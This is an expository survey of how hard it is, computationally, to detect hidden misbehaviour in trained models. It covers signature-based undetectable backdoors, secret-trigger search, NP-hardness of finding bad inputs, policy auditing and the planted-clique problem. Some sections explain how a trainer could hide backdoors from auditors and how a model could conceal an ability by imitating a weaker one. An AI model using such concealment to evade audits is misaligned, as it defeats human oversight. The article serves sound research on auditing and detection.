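# Whether hidden misbehaviour in trained models can be detected only at high computational cost

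## What an auditor must decide and how the cost is counted

A trained machine-learning model consists of a large collection of numbers, its weights, which a training algorithm has adjusted until the model gives good outputs on example data. At present nobody can read the model's behaviour off its weights as a programmer reads source code. People who receive a model from someone else, or who are unsure what their own model learned, therefore mostly examine it by running it on test inputs. The limits of such an examination are partly a question for computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. A signal can be present in a model's weights, in the sense that the weights determine it, even if no test can detect it in a reasonable time.

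An auditor examines a model to decide whether it has hidden misbehaviour. This means harmful behaviour, or an objective that produces it, that ordinary testing does not reveal. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the risk that a system shows no problems during training and evaluation and becomes harmful only when a particular condition arises in use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of past applications. But if the firm has built the classifier to approve any application that contains a slight change known only to the firm, the sample will almost certainly contain no application with that change, and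 the accuracy figures will look fine.

The firm in this example has planted a backdoor, a property of the model that gives anyone who knows a secret special control over its behaviour. A trigger is the input, or feature of inputs, on which hidden misbehaviour appears. Backdoors are planted deliberately, but hidden misbehaviour can also arise when training instils a bad objective that nobody intended. Researchers audit language models partly for this reason.

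### Three tasks that share a name

Researchers use "detection" for at least three tasks: deciding whether a model was altered, finding the trigger, and estimating how often the model misbehaves. AISI lists estimating rare failure probabilities as a research problem separate from backdoors.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025), a survey of planted-signal problems, mentions random networks that contain a group of unusually well-connected nodes. In some regimes, counting all the links reveals that the group exists, but no known fast method locates it. Conversely, an auditor with unlimited time could find the backdoors studied in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) by exhaustive search, but honestly trained models of the same design contain the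 same kind of abnormal inputs, so finding one does not show that anybody planted it. A low failure rate does not rule out deliberate misuse either, because someone who knows the trigger can make a model misbehave every time, even if it misbehaves on only one input in a trillion.

In another version of the trigger problem, the auditor does not have to search for the trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the auditor a single input while the model is in use and ask whether it is the trigger. They chose this easier question because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that deciding whether a model contains a backdoor can be infeasible.

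Statisticians use "detection" only for deciding whether a hidden signal is present, and call finding the signal "recovery". In a detection problem, the auditor receives one object, such as a dataset or a model's weights, and must say which of two probability distributions it was drawn from. Objects from the null distribution have nothing hidden in them, while those from the planted distribution contain a signal. Wein scores a test by adding the probability of a false alarm to the probability of a miss. A test that always answers "clean" never raises a false alarm but misses every signal, so its total is 1, and random guessing does no better. Detection is strong if the total tends to 0 as the problem grows, and weak if it only stays below 1 by some fixed margin.

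For models, Goldwasser and colleagues define the null distribution as the output of the honest training algorithm and the planted distribution as the output of the tampered one. Wein's framework assumes a statistician who knows both distributions completely, but the auditor of a commercial language model typically has one model and no certified clean ones to compare it with.

### Information, queries and computing time

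An audit can fail because there is too little data for any test to work, because the auditor cannot ask the model enough questions, or because the calculation takes too long. Data, queries and computing time are separate requirements, and having more of one does not necessarily make up for a shortage of another.

The difficulty of detecting a biased coin is purely informational. Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability either 1/2 or 1/2 + ε, and the auditor must say which. After t tosses, the biased coin leads the fair one by εt heads on average, while chance alone moves the count by about √t/2 (one standard deviation). The lead exceeds this noise only when t is at least of order 1/ε². With ε = 0.01, 10,000 tosses give around 5,000 heads from the fair coin and 5,100 from the biased one, with a standard deviation of 50, and a cut-off halfway between gives the wrong answer about one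 time in six. With 40,000 tosses, it errs about one time in forty. The order of heads and tails carries no further information, so a cleverer analysis of the same tosses would do no better. *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (Aaronson and Drucker, 2011) gives the general rule that order log(1/δ)/ε² tosses are both necessary and sufficient for an error probability of δ. The computer only has to count heads, so a faster one would not reduce the number of tosses needed.

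The number of tosses needed grows with the number of coins. *The Price of List Replicability* (2026) gives a lower bound of order d/ε² tosses for estimating the biases of d coins to within ε, and the bound holds even for an algorithm that chooses each coin based on earlier results. Suppose an auditor wants a model's failure rate on each of a thousand kinds of request, to within one percentage point, and has no prior idea of where the rates lie. The auditor should expect to need roughly ten million runs.

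The number of queries matters most to an auditor with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and read outputs. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, an auditor who submits N random queries will miss the misbehaviour with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN). When p is one in a million, the auditor will miss it 37 per cent of the time with a million queries and 5 per cent of the time with three million.

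An auditor with white-box access also sees all the weights. (Much of the backdoor literature uses "white-box" and "black-box" to describe the attacker's access; Goldwasser and colleagues use them for the auditor's.) The weights determine the model's output on every possible input, and therefore whether a harmful output exists and on what share of inputs it occurs. The obstacle is the computing time needed to work this out. The weights may not determine how the model came to behave as it does.

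Complexity theorists usually count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most a fixed power of the input size n. For n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a billion steps, which an ordinary computer completes in seconds. For an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps, the number of steps has 302 digits. The convention is crude, since it counts even an impractical n¹⁰⁰ algorithm as efficient. It also describes growth as n increases without limit, whereas an auditor has a single model of a single size. A theorem about polynomial time therefore does not establish how much computation a particular audit would need.

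Most of Wein's survey is about problems with a statistical-computational gap, a range of signal strengths over which the data contain enough information for exhaustive search to detect the signal, but every known polynomial-time method fails. The standard example is detecting a clique, a group of nodes that are all linked to one another, hidden in an otherwise random graph.

### Hard for some instances or for most

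A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on some instance, and hard on average if every fast algorithm fails on a noticeable share of the instances drawn from a given distribution. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) treats the relation between the two as one of the main open questions of the field. The two can differ widely. For example, finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. But Wein points out that fast algorithms can find a planted clique in a random graph if the clique is large enough.

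The same caution applies to neural networks. Any logical circuit has an equivalent neural network, a classical fact that Goldwasser and colleagues use in their constructions. Deciding whether any input makes a given network output 1 is therefore NP-hard, because the same problem is NP-hard for circuits. This result has little bearing on real audits, because the hard instances are networks that encode difficult logical puzzles, and ordinary training may never produce one. A random graph or a trained model is drawn from some distribution, so a hardness claim is useful to an auditor only if it concerns that distribution. Worst-case hardness is not enough for a malicious trainer either. The trainer needs a procedure that reliably produces hard instances along with the secret needed to solve them, which requires average-case hardness over the procedure's outputs.

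How large a share of instances must be hard for detection to count as hard depends on what the test is for. A fast test that caught 30 per cent of backdoored models and rarely flagged a clean one would be very useful to an auditor, even though it would be a poor algorithm by most standards.

### Undetectability and the cryptography behind it

The cryptographic definition of undetectability excludes even partial success of this kind. An alteration is computationally undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the altered model from a clean one noticeably better than chance. In the formal version that Goldwasser and colleagues use, every such test outputs "altered" with nearly the same probability on both distributions, and the difference shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c. An alteration is statistically undetectable if no test of any running time does noticeably better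 than chance. This is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. An auditor with enough computing power could in principle still identify an alteration that is only computationally undetectable. If the alteration is statistically undetectable, extra computing power does not help the auditor decide whether the model was altered, though it may still help in searching for a trigger. Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical undetectability for a class of networks whose first layer is random.

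Proofs of undetectability often use two cryptographic notions. The first is the one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an input that f maps to the same value, except with tiny probability. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since nobody knows a fast way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that no cryptographic task is possible unless one-way functions exist.

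Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. The difficulty is that the rewriting must run in polynomial time. With unlimited time, one could output the alphabetically first program of that size with the same behaviour, an observation that *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) repeats from the work that introduced the idea. For years cryptographers could build obfuscators only on assumptions invented for the purpose, and others then broke several of those assumptions. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) derived an obfuscator from four older assumptions: two about noisy linear equations, one about a type of algebraic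 group and one about very simple pseudorandom generators. Bogdanov and colleagues still describe constructions that depend on obfuscation as far from practical. The definition does not directly cover a clean model and a backdoored one, because their outputs differ on the trigger, so proofs that use obfuscation against an auditor have to combine it with other tools.

### Why the hardness results are conditional

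No one has proved unconditionally that any of these detection problems lacks a fast algorithm, because such a proof would typically also show that P and NP differ, which has been an open question since the early 1970s. P is the class of problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. Finding a hidden signal is typically a problem in NP, since an auditor who is shown the signal, such as a clique, can verify it quickly. If P were equal to NP, there would also be a fast way to find it.

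Assuming that P and NP differ is not enough either. Wein writes that nobody currently has the tools to derive the hardness of these statistical problems from that assumption, and Bogdanov and Trevisan say much the same of one-way functions. So each result relies on a more specific assumption or a more limited kind of evidence, and these vary considerably in strength. Some proofs assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. This is about as solid as such assumptions get, since new encryption standards also depend on it and, unusually, worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness for these problems. Other proofs assume that the planted clique problem is hard, because decades of effort have produced no fast algorithm for small cliques. For other results, the evidence is a theorem that a restricted family of methods fails, such as low-degree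 polynomial tests, which compute a polynomial of small degree in the data and compare it with a threshold. Wein, who has done much to develop the low-degree approach, asks readers not to be overconfident about the conjectures it supports.

Informational limits, such as the coin bound, can be proved without cryptographic assumptions. Bogdanov and colleagues need such assumptions for their claim that outsiders cannot find the abnormal inputs, but not for their claim that altered and honest models look alike.

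Detection problems as different as those for a random graph and a language model can be compared by asking the same five questions about each. Does the auditor see the outputs, the weights, or perhaps the training data? Does anyone know the null distribution or have a model that is certainly clean? Did an adversary with a secret key hide the signal, did a researcher plant it as a test, or did it arise in training without anyone steering the process that way? How much data, how many queries and how much time does the best known test need? Is the claim of hardness based on a theorem, a cryptographic assumption, the failure of one family of tests, or only the fact that nobody has found a better test so far?

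## A model that misbehaves on one secret input

Suppose a model behaves well on every input except one secret 64-bit string, which somebody chose at random. An auditor with black-box access submits strings one at a time. Until the auditor submits the secret string, every answer is the same as a clean model's, so the answers don't help the auditor choose what to try next. After q different queries, the auditor has found the string with probability q/2⁶⁴. Ruling out such a string requires all 2⁶⁴ queries, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take 584 years at a billion queries a second.

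This bound needs no cryptographic assumption, and cleverer analysis of the answers cannot improve on it. More hardware would shorten the search, and a million machines of that speed would finish in about five hours. But each extra bit doubles the work, and a 128-bit string would take them about 10¹⁶ years. Language models read text in units called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ strings of four tokens. That is more than 2⁶⁴, so a secret of only four tokens can be as hard to find by search as a 64-bit string.

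A model may also misbehave on many inputs, with some probability p on a random one. The chance of missing this in N random queries is about e^(−pN), so about 3/p queries give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. An auditor who sees no failure in N runs can claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/N, provided that the test inputs resemble those the model will meet in use. That bound may be too weak for a widely used model. A model that fails on one input in ten million will pass an audit of a million runs about nine times out of ten, but if it handles a billion requests a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day. Methods that use the weights may be able to estimate p with less computation.

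### Searching the weights for a bad input

An auditor with white-box access may not have to guess the secret string. If the model simply compares its input with a stored copy of the string, the auditor can read it off the weights. But unless P equals NP, no fast method can work for every network, even among networks with a single hidden layer. The units in such a layer are typically rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each ReLU takes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, z, and outputs σ(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of these values.

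*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, a short online post, proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input pushes the output of such a network above a threshold. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The proof translates each formula into a network that reaches the threshold exactly when such an assignment exists.

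Let an input of +1 stand for true and −1 for false. Since the network accepts any real number, the construction has to make all other values useless. For each variable x it includes the term

g(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) − 2σ(x − 1) − 2σ(−x − 1).

This function equals |x| when x is between −1 and 1, and 2 − |x| otherwise. Its maximum is 1, which it reaches only at +1 and −1. With n variables, the sum of these terms reaches n only if every input is +1 or −1.

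Each clause then contributes a penalty. For the clause (x₁ or x₂ or not x₃), the network adds −σ(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2). If x₁ and x₂ are false and x₃ is true, the clause fails, the expression in brackets is 3 − 2 = 1, and the output drops by 1. If the clause holds, the expression is at most −1 and the penalty is 0.

The post's example has four variables and four clauses:

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₃ or x₄) and (x₂ or not x₃ or not x₄) and (x₁ or not x₂ or x₄).

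The corresponding network has 20 hidden units, four for each variable and one for each clause, and the threshold is 4. Setting x₁ and x₃ to true and the other two to false satisfies every clause, so the output is 4. If x₃ is false instead, the second clause fails and the output is 3. Of the sixteen possible assignments, nine give 4, six give 3, and one gives 2 because it breaks two clauses. Sixteen assignments are easy to check, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰. Because the network is hardly larger than the formula, a fast method for finding bad inputs in every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

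The hard instances are again networks that encode a logical formula, and trained networks may be much easier to search. The post treats searching trained networks as a separate problem, in which the auditor must identify which networks from an ordinary training process happen to have a bad input. It mentions a conjecture that this problem is easy, but offers no evidence either way. The worst case is even harder for other architectures. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites a proof that checking simple properties of an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can require exponentially growing memory. He adds that such results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

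### Exact verification in 2025 and 2026

Some programs try either to prove that no input in a specified region makes a given network produce a bad output, or to find an input that does. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026. It computes upper and lower limits on each unit's value over the whole region, working through the network layer by layer. If the limits on the output exclude the bad result, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the program splits the problem, for example into one case where a particular ReLU outputs zero and another where it does not, and tries again. Each round of splitting can double the number of cases.

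*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. Most of the tasks concern a small region around one known input, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. A few tasks cover every state a system can be in, but those networks have only two to six inputs. One test uses image-classifying transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Its designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Both reports call neural-network verification an open problem.

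The best tool, α,β-CROWN, can fail to complete such proofs even for image classifiers trained to make them possible. In an experiment in the 2026 report, it had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks on six classifiers. It ran out of time on 2,994 checks, about 5 per cent overall and 14 per cent for the worst network.

The competition also uses networks with planted bad inputs to catch errors in the tools. One set encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables in a single hidden layer, much as in the proof above. Another contains bad inputs that the usual gradient-based search methods tend to miss.

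To rule out a secret string in a language model, a tool would have to cover every possible prompt, in a network far larger than any of these. Nothing in the competition results suggests that current tools could do that, or shows that it is impossible.

### A condition that is easy to check and infeasible to meet

A malicious trainer needs hard problem instances with known solutions, and one-way functions provide them. The trainer picks a random secret x and publishes f(x), where f is a one-way function. Anyone can test a proposed value by applying f and comparing the result with f(x), but finding a value that passes requires inverting f.

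A digital signature extends this idea to messages. The owner of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can quickly check it. Without the signing key, a polynomial-time algorithm has only a tiny probability of producing a valid signature for a new message, even if it can obtain valid signatures on many other messages that it selects. Cryptographers can build signature schemes like this from any one-way function.

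Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to prove that, if one-way functions exist, any model can be given a backdoor that no polynomial-time auditor with black-box access can detect. The altered model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so an auditor can tell them apart only by submitting such an input. If an auditor could do this with noticeable probability, anyone could use its procedure to forge signatures, which contradicts the security of the scheme.

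A long random string is as hard to find as a valid signature for an auditor who can only submit queries, and it requires no cryptographic assumption. Signatures hide the backdoor better when outsiders know more. Even an auditor who has all the weights cannot feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree, because the weights contain only the public key. Someone who records inputs that activate the backdoor also cannot use them to make new ones, whereas a single recorded use of a secret string reveals the string.

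An auditor who reads the weights may still find the signature check, and could reject the model for that reason without finding a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues do not claim white-box undetectability for this construction, though they prove it for certain networks with a random first layer.

### Policies that earn the same reward

The counting argument for a secret string also applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as possible. The trained system follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Many policies can earn the same reward but act differently in rare states. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) ask how many queries an auditor needs to identify which of these policies a system follows. In each query, the auditor names a state and learns the probability of every action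 there.

Their lower bound applies to M near-optimal policies whose occupancies differ from one another by a total variation distance of more than 2/H. A policy's occupancy is the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, and H is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. The bound also requires that, in any one state, all but at most b of the policies give the same default answer, so seeing that answer eliminates at most b candidates. After n queries, the auditor names the right policy with probability at most (nb + 1)/M, so reliable identification takes about M/b queries. In Shihab and colleagues' example, the starting state leads to M corridors, every action earns the same reward, and each policy does something unusual in just one corridor. With 1,024 corridors, a 90 per cent chance of naming the right policy takes 921 queries.

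"Exponentially" in the title means exponentially in the number of bits needed to name a policy, which is 10 in this example. The 921 queries are few compared with the environment's almost 17 million states. Detection becomes impractical only when the number of possible hiding places is enormous, as it is for 64-bit strings.

An audit is not necessarily hard just because many policies are equally good. An 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, all earning the same reward. An auditor who asks for the policy's action at each square along the route identifies it in 14 queries, because each answer rules out many routes.

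An auditor who sees only one randomly chosen action per query needs more queries, just as detecting a slight bias in a coin takes many tosses. If the probability of some action is 0.54 instead of 0.50 in one of 1,024 candidate states, the bound is on the order of 640,000 samples.

Shihab and colleagues also prove that a different training objective can remove the ambiguity. The trainer chooses a trusted reference policy that already earns the maximum reward, then subtracts from every policy's score λ times the distance between its occupancy and the reference's. Any policy that scores within α of the best must then lie within α/λ of the reference. On a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest routes and α = 0.01, setting λ = 0.02 leaves 16 routes within α of the best score, and λ = 0.1 leaves only the reference. They acknowledge that this requires a trustworthy reference and a reliable way to measure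 the distance in large systems. The method is also weak against rare triggers, because a policy that misbehaves only in a state it seldom reaches can have nearly the same occupancy as the reference.

### Differences that behaviour cannot reveal

An auditor with unlimited time and queries could try every 64-bit string. But if two models give the same output on every input the auditor can submit, the auditor cannot use those outputs to tell the models apart.

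Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, applies this observation to models that hide an ability. He assumes that a model's output depends on the input only through what the model perceives, so a model that cannot tell two inputs apart must answer both in the same way. An auditor who can tell them apart can expose this weakness by testing both. But a model that can distinguish sound proofs from subtly flawed ones can answer exactly as a model without that ability would, and no amount of computing time would let an auditor tell the two models apart from their behaviour. Passing a test can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but failing one does not establish a maximum unless the model is using its full ability.

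The result depends on the imitation being exact. A real model might imitate a weaker one imperfectly, and a sufficiently discerning auditor could then notice the difference. Mahran also does not count the computation the imitation requires, and his assumptions exclude models that carry memory from one query to the next. An auditor with access to the weights can also look beyond a model's ordinary behaviour. Mahran cites published experiments in which researchers exposed deliberate underperformance by adding random noise to a model's weights.

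## A clique hidden in a random graph

In the planted clique problem, the auditor sees the entire graph, knows both the null and the planted distribution exactly, and looks for a signal at a random location. There is no secret key and no limit on queries, so any difficulty must come from a shortage of data or computing time.

A graph from the null distribution has n nodes, and each pair is linked with probability 1/2, independently of the other pairs. A graph from the planted distribution starts the same way, but then k nodes are picked at random and every missing link between them is added, so that they form a clique.

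### A clique of 40 nodes and a clique of 1,000

Random graphs contain small cliques by chance, so a planted one stands out only if it is larger. A set of r nodes has r(r − 1)/2 pairs and forms a clique with probability 2^(−r(r−1)/2). A graph with a million nodes has about 10¹⁹² sets of 40 nodes, but each is a clique with probability about 10⁻²³⁵. The expected number of such cliques is therefore about 10⁻⁴³, and an auditor who finds one can be confident that it did not arise by chance.

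A clique hidden in a random graph of n nodes becomes detectable at a size of about 2 log₂ n, which is about 40 for a million nodes. Mao (2025) proves in *A Tutorial on the Method of Orthogonal Polynomials for Random Graphs* that, for any fixed ε > 0, exhaustive search detects a clique of more than (2 + ε) log₂ n nodes with an error probability that tends to 0 as n grows. If the clique has at most (2 − ε) log₂ n nodes, no test does noticeably better than guessing, however long it runs.

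Fast methods need a much larger clique. The simplest is to look for nodes with unusually many links. A node in the clique has about k/2 extra links, while the number of links per node varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √n/2. In a graph with a million nodes, each member of a clique of 10,000 has about 5,000 extra links, or ten standard deviations. Other nodes almost never have that many by chance, so the auditor can find the clique by picking the 10,000 nodes with the most links. With a clique of 1,000, the extra links amount to only one standard deviation, and more than 100,000 nodes outside the clique have at least that many extra links by chance.

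Kučera described this method in 1995 for cliques of order √(n log n), according to Kunisky and Mao (2026), *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*. Three years later, Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov removed the logarithm with a spectral method, which uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix that records the links and recovers cliques of at least 10√n nodes. Later methods lowered the constant, but Kunisky and Mao know of no polynomial-time algorithm that works when k grows more slowly than √n.

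The failure of a single method is weak evidence that a problem is hard. In 1992 Jerrum analysed a natural random walk that moves from clique to clique to find larger ones, and showed that it fails on small planted cliques. But Kunisky and Mao note that this walk also fails for cliques of order √n, where several other methods succeed, including a modified version of the walk. A convincing argument has to show that a large family of algorithms fails, such as tests that compute low-degree polynomials.

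### Tests that compute polynomials

Each pair of nodes is given a number x, which is +1 if the pair is linked and −1 if not. A graph with a million nodes then becomes a list of about 500 billion numbers. A polynomial in these numbers is a weighted sum of products of them, and its degree is the largest number of x's in any one product.

Counting links is a test of degree 1. A random graph with a million nodes has about 250 billion links, with a standard deviation of about 354,000. A planted clique of 10,000 nodes adds about 25 million links, or 71 standard deviations. A clique of 100 nodes adds about 2,475, or 0.007 standard deviations, which is too small a change to detect by counting links.

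Counting triangles is a test of degree 3. An ordinary triangle count mostly reflects how many links the graph has, so theorists use a signed count, which multiplies the three x's for each set of three nodes and adds up the products. In a random graph, +1 and −1 are equally likely, so the products nearly cancel, whereas inside a clique every product is +1.

Spectral methods also compute polynomials, though of higher degree. Arrange the x's in an n × n matrix with zeros on the diagonal. For a random graph, the eigenvalues of this matrix lie between about −2√n and 2√n, which is ±2,000 for a million nodes. A clique of 10,000 nodes produces an eigenvalue of about 10,000. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the trace of the matrix's pth power equals the sum of the pth powers of its eigenvalues. This trace is also a polynomial of degree p in the x's, with one product for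 every walk that returns to its starting node after p steps. For p = 10, the tenth powers of a random graph's million eigenvalues add up to at most about 10⁶ × 2,000¹⁰, or 10³⁹. The clique's eigenvalue adds about 10⁴⁰, so a threshold between the two detects the clique.

The power must be high enough for one eigenvalue to outweigh n others. If the largest eigenvalue exceeds the rest by a constant factor, this takes a power of order log n. Schramm and Wein (2020), in *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials*, give a similar argument for methods that compute the leading eigenvector. They extend it to approximate message passing, in which each node repeatedly updates an estimate using the other nodes' estimates. Both kinds of method usually amount to polynomials of degree at most about log n.

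### The degree-D advantage

To show that every polynomial of degree at most D fails, one needs a measure of how well the best of them could do. The degree-D advantage is the largest possible value of

(mean of f under the planted distribution) / √(mean of f² under the null distribution)

over all polynomials f of degree at most D. A constant polynomial scores 1, so the advantage is never below 1. If it is very close to 1, no polynomial of that degree does much better than ignoring the graph.

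For planted clique, the calculation is short. Let S be a set of pairs, pictured as a small subgraph, and let x_S be the product of the x's for those pairs. Since x² is always 1, no product needs to include the same x twice. Every polynomial of degree at most D is therefore a sum of terms c_S x_S, where each S has at most D pairs and the c_S are weights.

Under the null distribution, each x_S² equals 1. The product of x_S and x_T for two different subgraphs averages 0, because it contains at least one independent x that is as likely to be +1 as −1. The mean of f² is therefore the sum of the squared weights, Σ c_S².

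Suppose that S touches v nodes. Under the planted distribution, x_S is 1 if all of them are in the clique. If any of them is outside, at least one of the x's is still random, so x_S averages to 0. The mean of x_S is therefore the probability that all v nodes belong to the clique, which is about (k/n)^v. (It is exactly that if each node joins the clique independently with probability k/n, and slightly less if the clique has exactly k nodes.) The mean of f is then Σ c_S (k/n)^v.

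By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is largest when each weight c_S is proportional to (k/n)^v. Substituting these weights gives

(degree-D advantage)² = Σ (k/n)^(2v),

where the sum runs over all subgraphs with at most D edges. The empty subgraph contributes 1, and everything above 1 comes from subgraphs that could help to reveal the clique.

Mao proves that if the amount by which this sum exceeds 1 stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of degree D can have a gap between its planted and null means that is much larger than its standard deviations. If that amount tends to 0, the gap cannot even be comparable to them. A large advantage does not guarantee a good test, because it does not account for how much f varies under the planted distribution. A polynomial can have a high planted mean because it occasionally takes enormous values.

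### A graph with a million nodes

The number of ways to fit a shape with v nodes into the graph is about n^v, divided by a factor for the shape's symmetries. Each copy contributes (k/n)^(2v), so together the copies contribute about (k²/n)^v, divided by the same factor. The threshold is √n because k²/n is less than 1 exactly when k is less than √n. For a million nodes, √n is 1,000, and the simplest shapes contribute as follows.

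| Shape | Nodes | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edge | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Path of two edges | 3 | 0.0000005 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| Triangle | 3 | 0.00000017 | 0.17 | 170,000 |

The edge term is the square of the number of standard deviations by which the clique raises the link count, so 0.007 standard deviations gives about 0.00005 and 71 gives about 5,000. For a clique of 100 nodes, triangles contribute even less than edges.

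Larger shapes need a separate check because the number of possible subgraphs on v given nodes, 2^(v(v−1)/2), eventually grows faster than (k²/n)^v shrinks. For k = 100, all the shapes with fewer than 20 nodes together contribute less than 0.001, but the total passes 1 once shapes with a few more nodes are included. Most of these larger shapes have 100 edges or more. Nobody could evaluate the corresponding polynomial term by term, because there are about 10¹⁰⁶ ways to choose 21 nodes from a million. Exhaustive search is also infeasible, because there are about 10⁴⁴² sets of 100 nodes, and even an auditor who looked only for a clique of 40 would have to search the 10¹⁹² sets mentioned above.

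Mao's tutorial gives the general theorem, and the low-degree calculation already appears in Hopkins's 2018 thesis. Suppose that k is at most n^(1/2−ε) for some fixed ε > 0, and that D grows more slowly than (log n / log log n)². Then the squared advantage tends to 1. The proof bounds the number of subgraphs with at most D edges on a given set of v nodes. There are at most 2^(v√D) of them if v is at most 2√D, and fewer than about v^(2D) if v is larger. For D in this range, neither bound grows fast enough to offset the factor (k²/n)^v, which is at most n^(−2εv).

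With no limit on the degree, the same sum gives the informational threshold. Mao shows that if k is at most (2 − ε) log₂ n, the total contribution of all possible subgraphs tends to 0. Every function of a graph can be written as a polynomial in the x's, so this rules out every test, including slow ones.

### Cliques of a fixed fraction of √n

The theorem does not cover cliques of λ√n nodes, where λ is a constant below 1. Polynomial-time methods can find these, but they become slower as λ shrinks. Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov proposed guessing a few of the clique's members and keeping only the nodes linked to all of them. If the guess is right, the rest of the clique remains, while each guessed node removes about half of the other nodes. The clique is then easier to find, but the auditor may have to try many guesses. If the guesses are random, each additional node multiplies the number of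 attempts by about √n.

The sum over subgraphs also explains one of the constants in this range. Suppose the auditor uses only trees, which are connected shapes without loops. There are v^(v−2) trees on v labelled nodes, and dividing by the v! ways to order the nodes gives a number that grows roughly like e^v. Trees with v nodes therefore contribute about (eλ²)^v, which increases with v once λ exceeds 1/√e, or about 0.61. In 2015, Deshpande and Montanari published a message-passing algorithm that recovers cliques down to the corresponding size in time close to n², which is nearly as fast as reading the graph. They asked whether the constant marked a fundamental limit.

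Kunisky and Mao give strong evidence that it does not. By counting shapes slightly more complicated than trees, they detect and recover cliques down to 0.332√n in time about n^2.37. The exponent is that of the fastest known algorithm for matrix multiplication. Many theorists believe it can be lowered to 2, in which case the clique algorithm would also run in time close to n². Counting more complicated shapes makes it possible to find still smaller cliques. For λ = 0.076, Kunisky and Mao reduce the running time from about n⁵ to about n^4.2.

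In a graph with a million nodes, 0.076√n is 76, so this algorithm applies to a clique of 100. It would take about 10²⁵ steps, ignoring the constants and slowly growing factors that the formula leaves out. That is still far too many for an auditor, but far fewer than 10⁴⁴². The √n threshold describes what happens as graphs grow and k becomes ever smaller relative to √n, so it does not give an exact cutoff for k in a graph of one particular size.

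### From degree to running time

One direction of the link between degree and running time is obvious. A polynomial of degree D in N numbers has at most about N^D terms, so for any fixed D a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time by working through the terms one by one.

The other half is a conjecture, which is roughly that if every polynomial of degree up to D fails, so does every algorithm that runs in time up to e^D, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Degree log n then corresponds to polynomial time, and a degree that grows like a power of n corresponds to a time exponential in a power of n. Hopkins proposed a version of this for a broad class of detection problems in 2018. In *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019), Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira present the method as a way to predict how much time a problem requires. Schramm and Wein acknowledge that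 there is no evident reason for the failure of low-degree polynomials to imply anything about more powerful algorithms.

Evaluating a polynomial of degree log n term by term takes about n^(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial. Spectral methods are faster because repeated matrix multiplication produces the total without listing the terms. Some polynomials of degree log n can therefore be computed in polynomial time, so theorists want to see polynomials fail at degrees well above log n before they take the failure as evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

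The theorem for planted clique meets that standard, since it covers degrees up to nearly (log n)². By the rule of thumb, detection should then take nearly n^(log n) steps. An exhaustive search over sets of slightly more than 2 log₂ n nodes takes about that long. Each such set contains about 2(log₂ n)² pairs, so multiplying indicators for all of them gives a polynomial of that degree that detects the clique. The theorem's degree bound is therefore close to the best possible.

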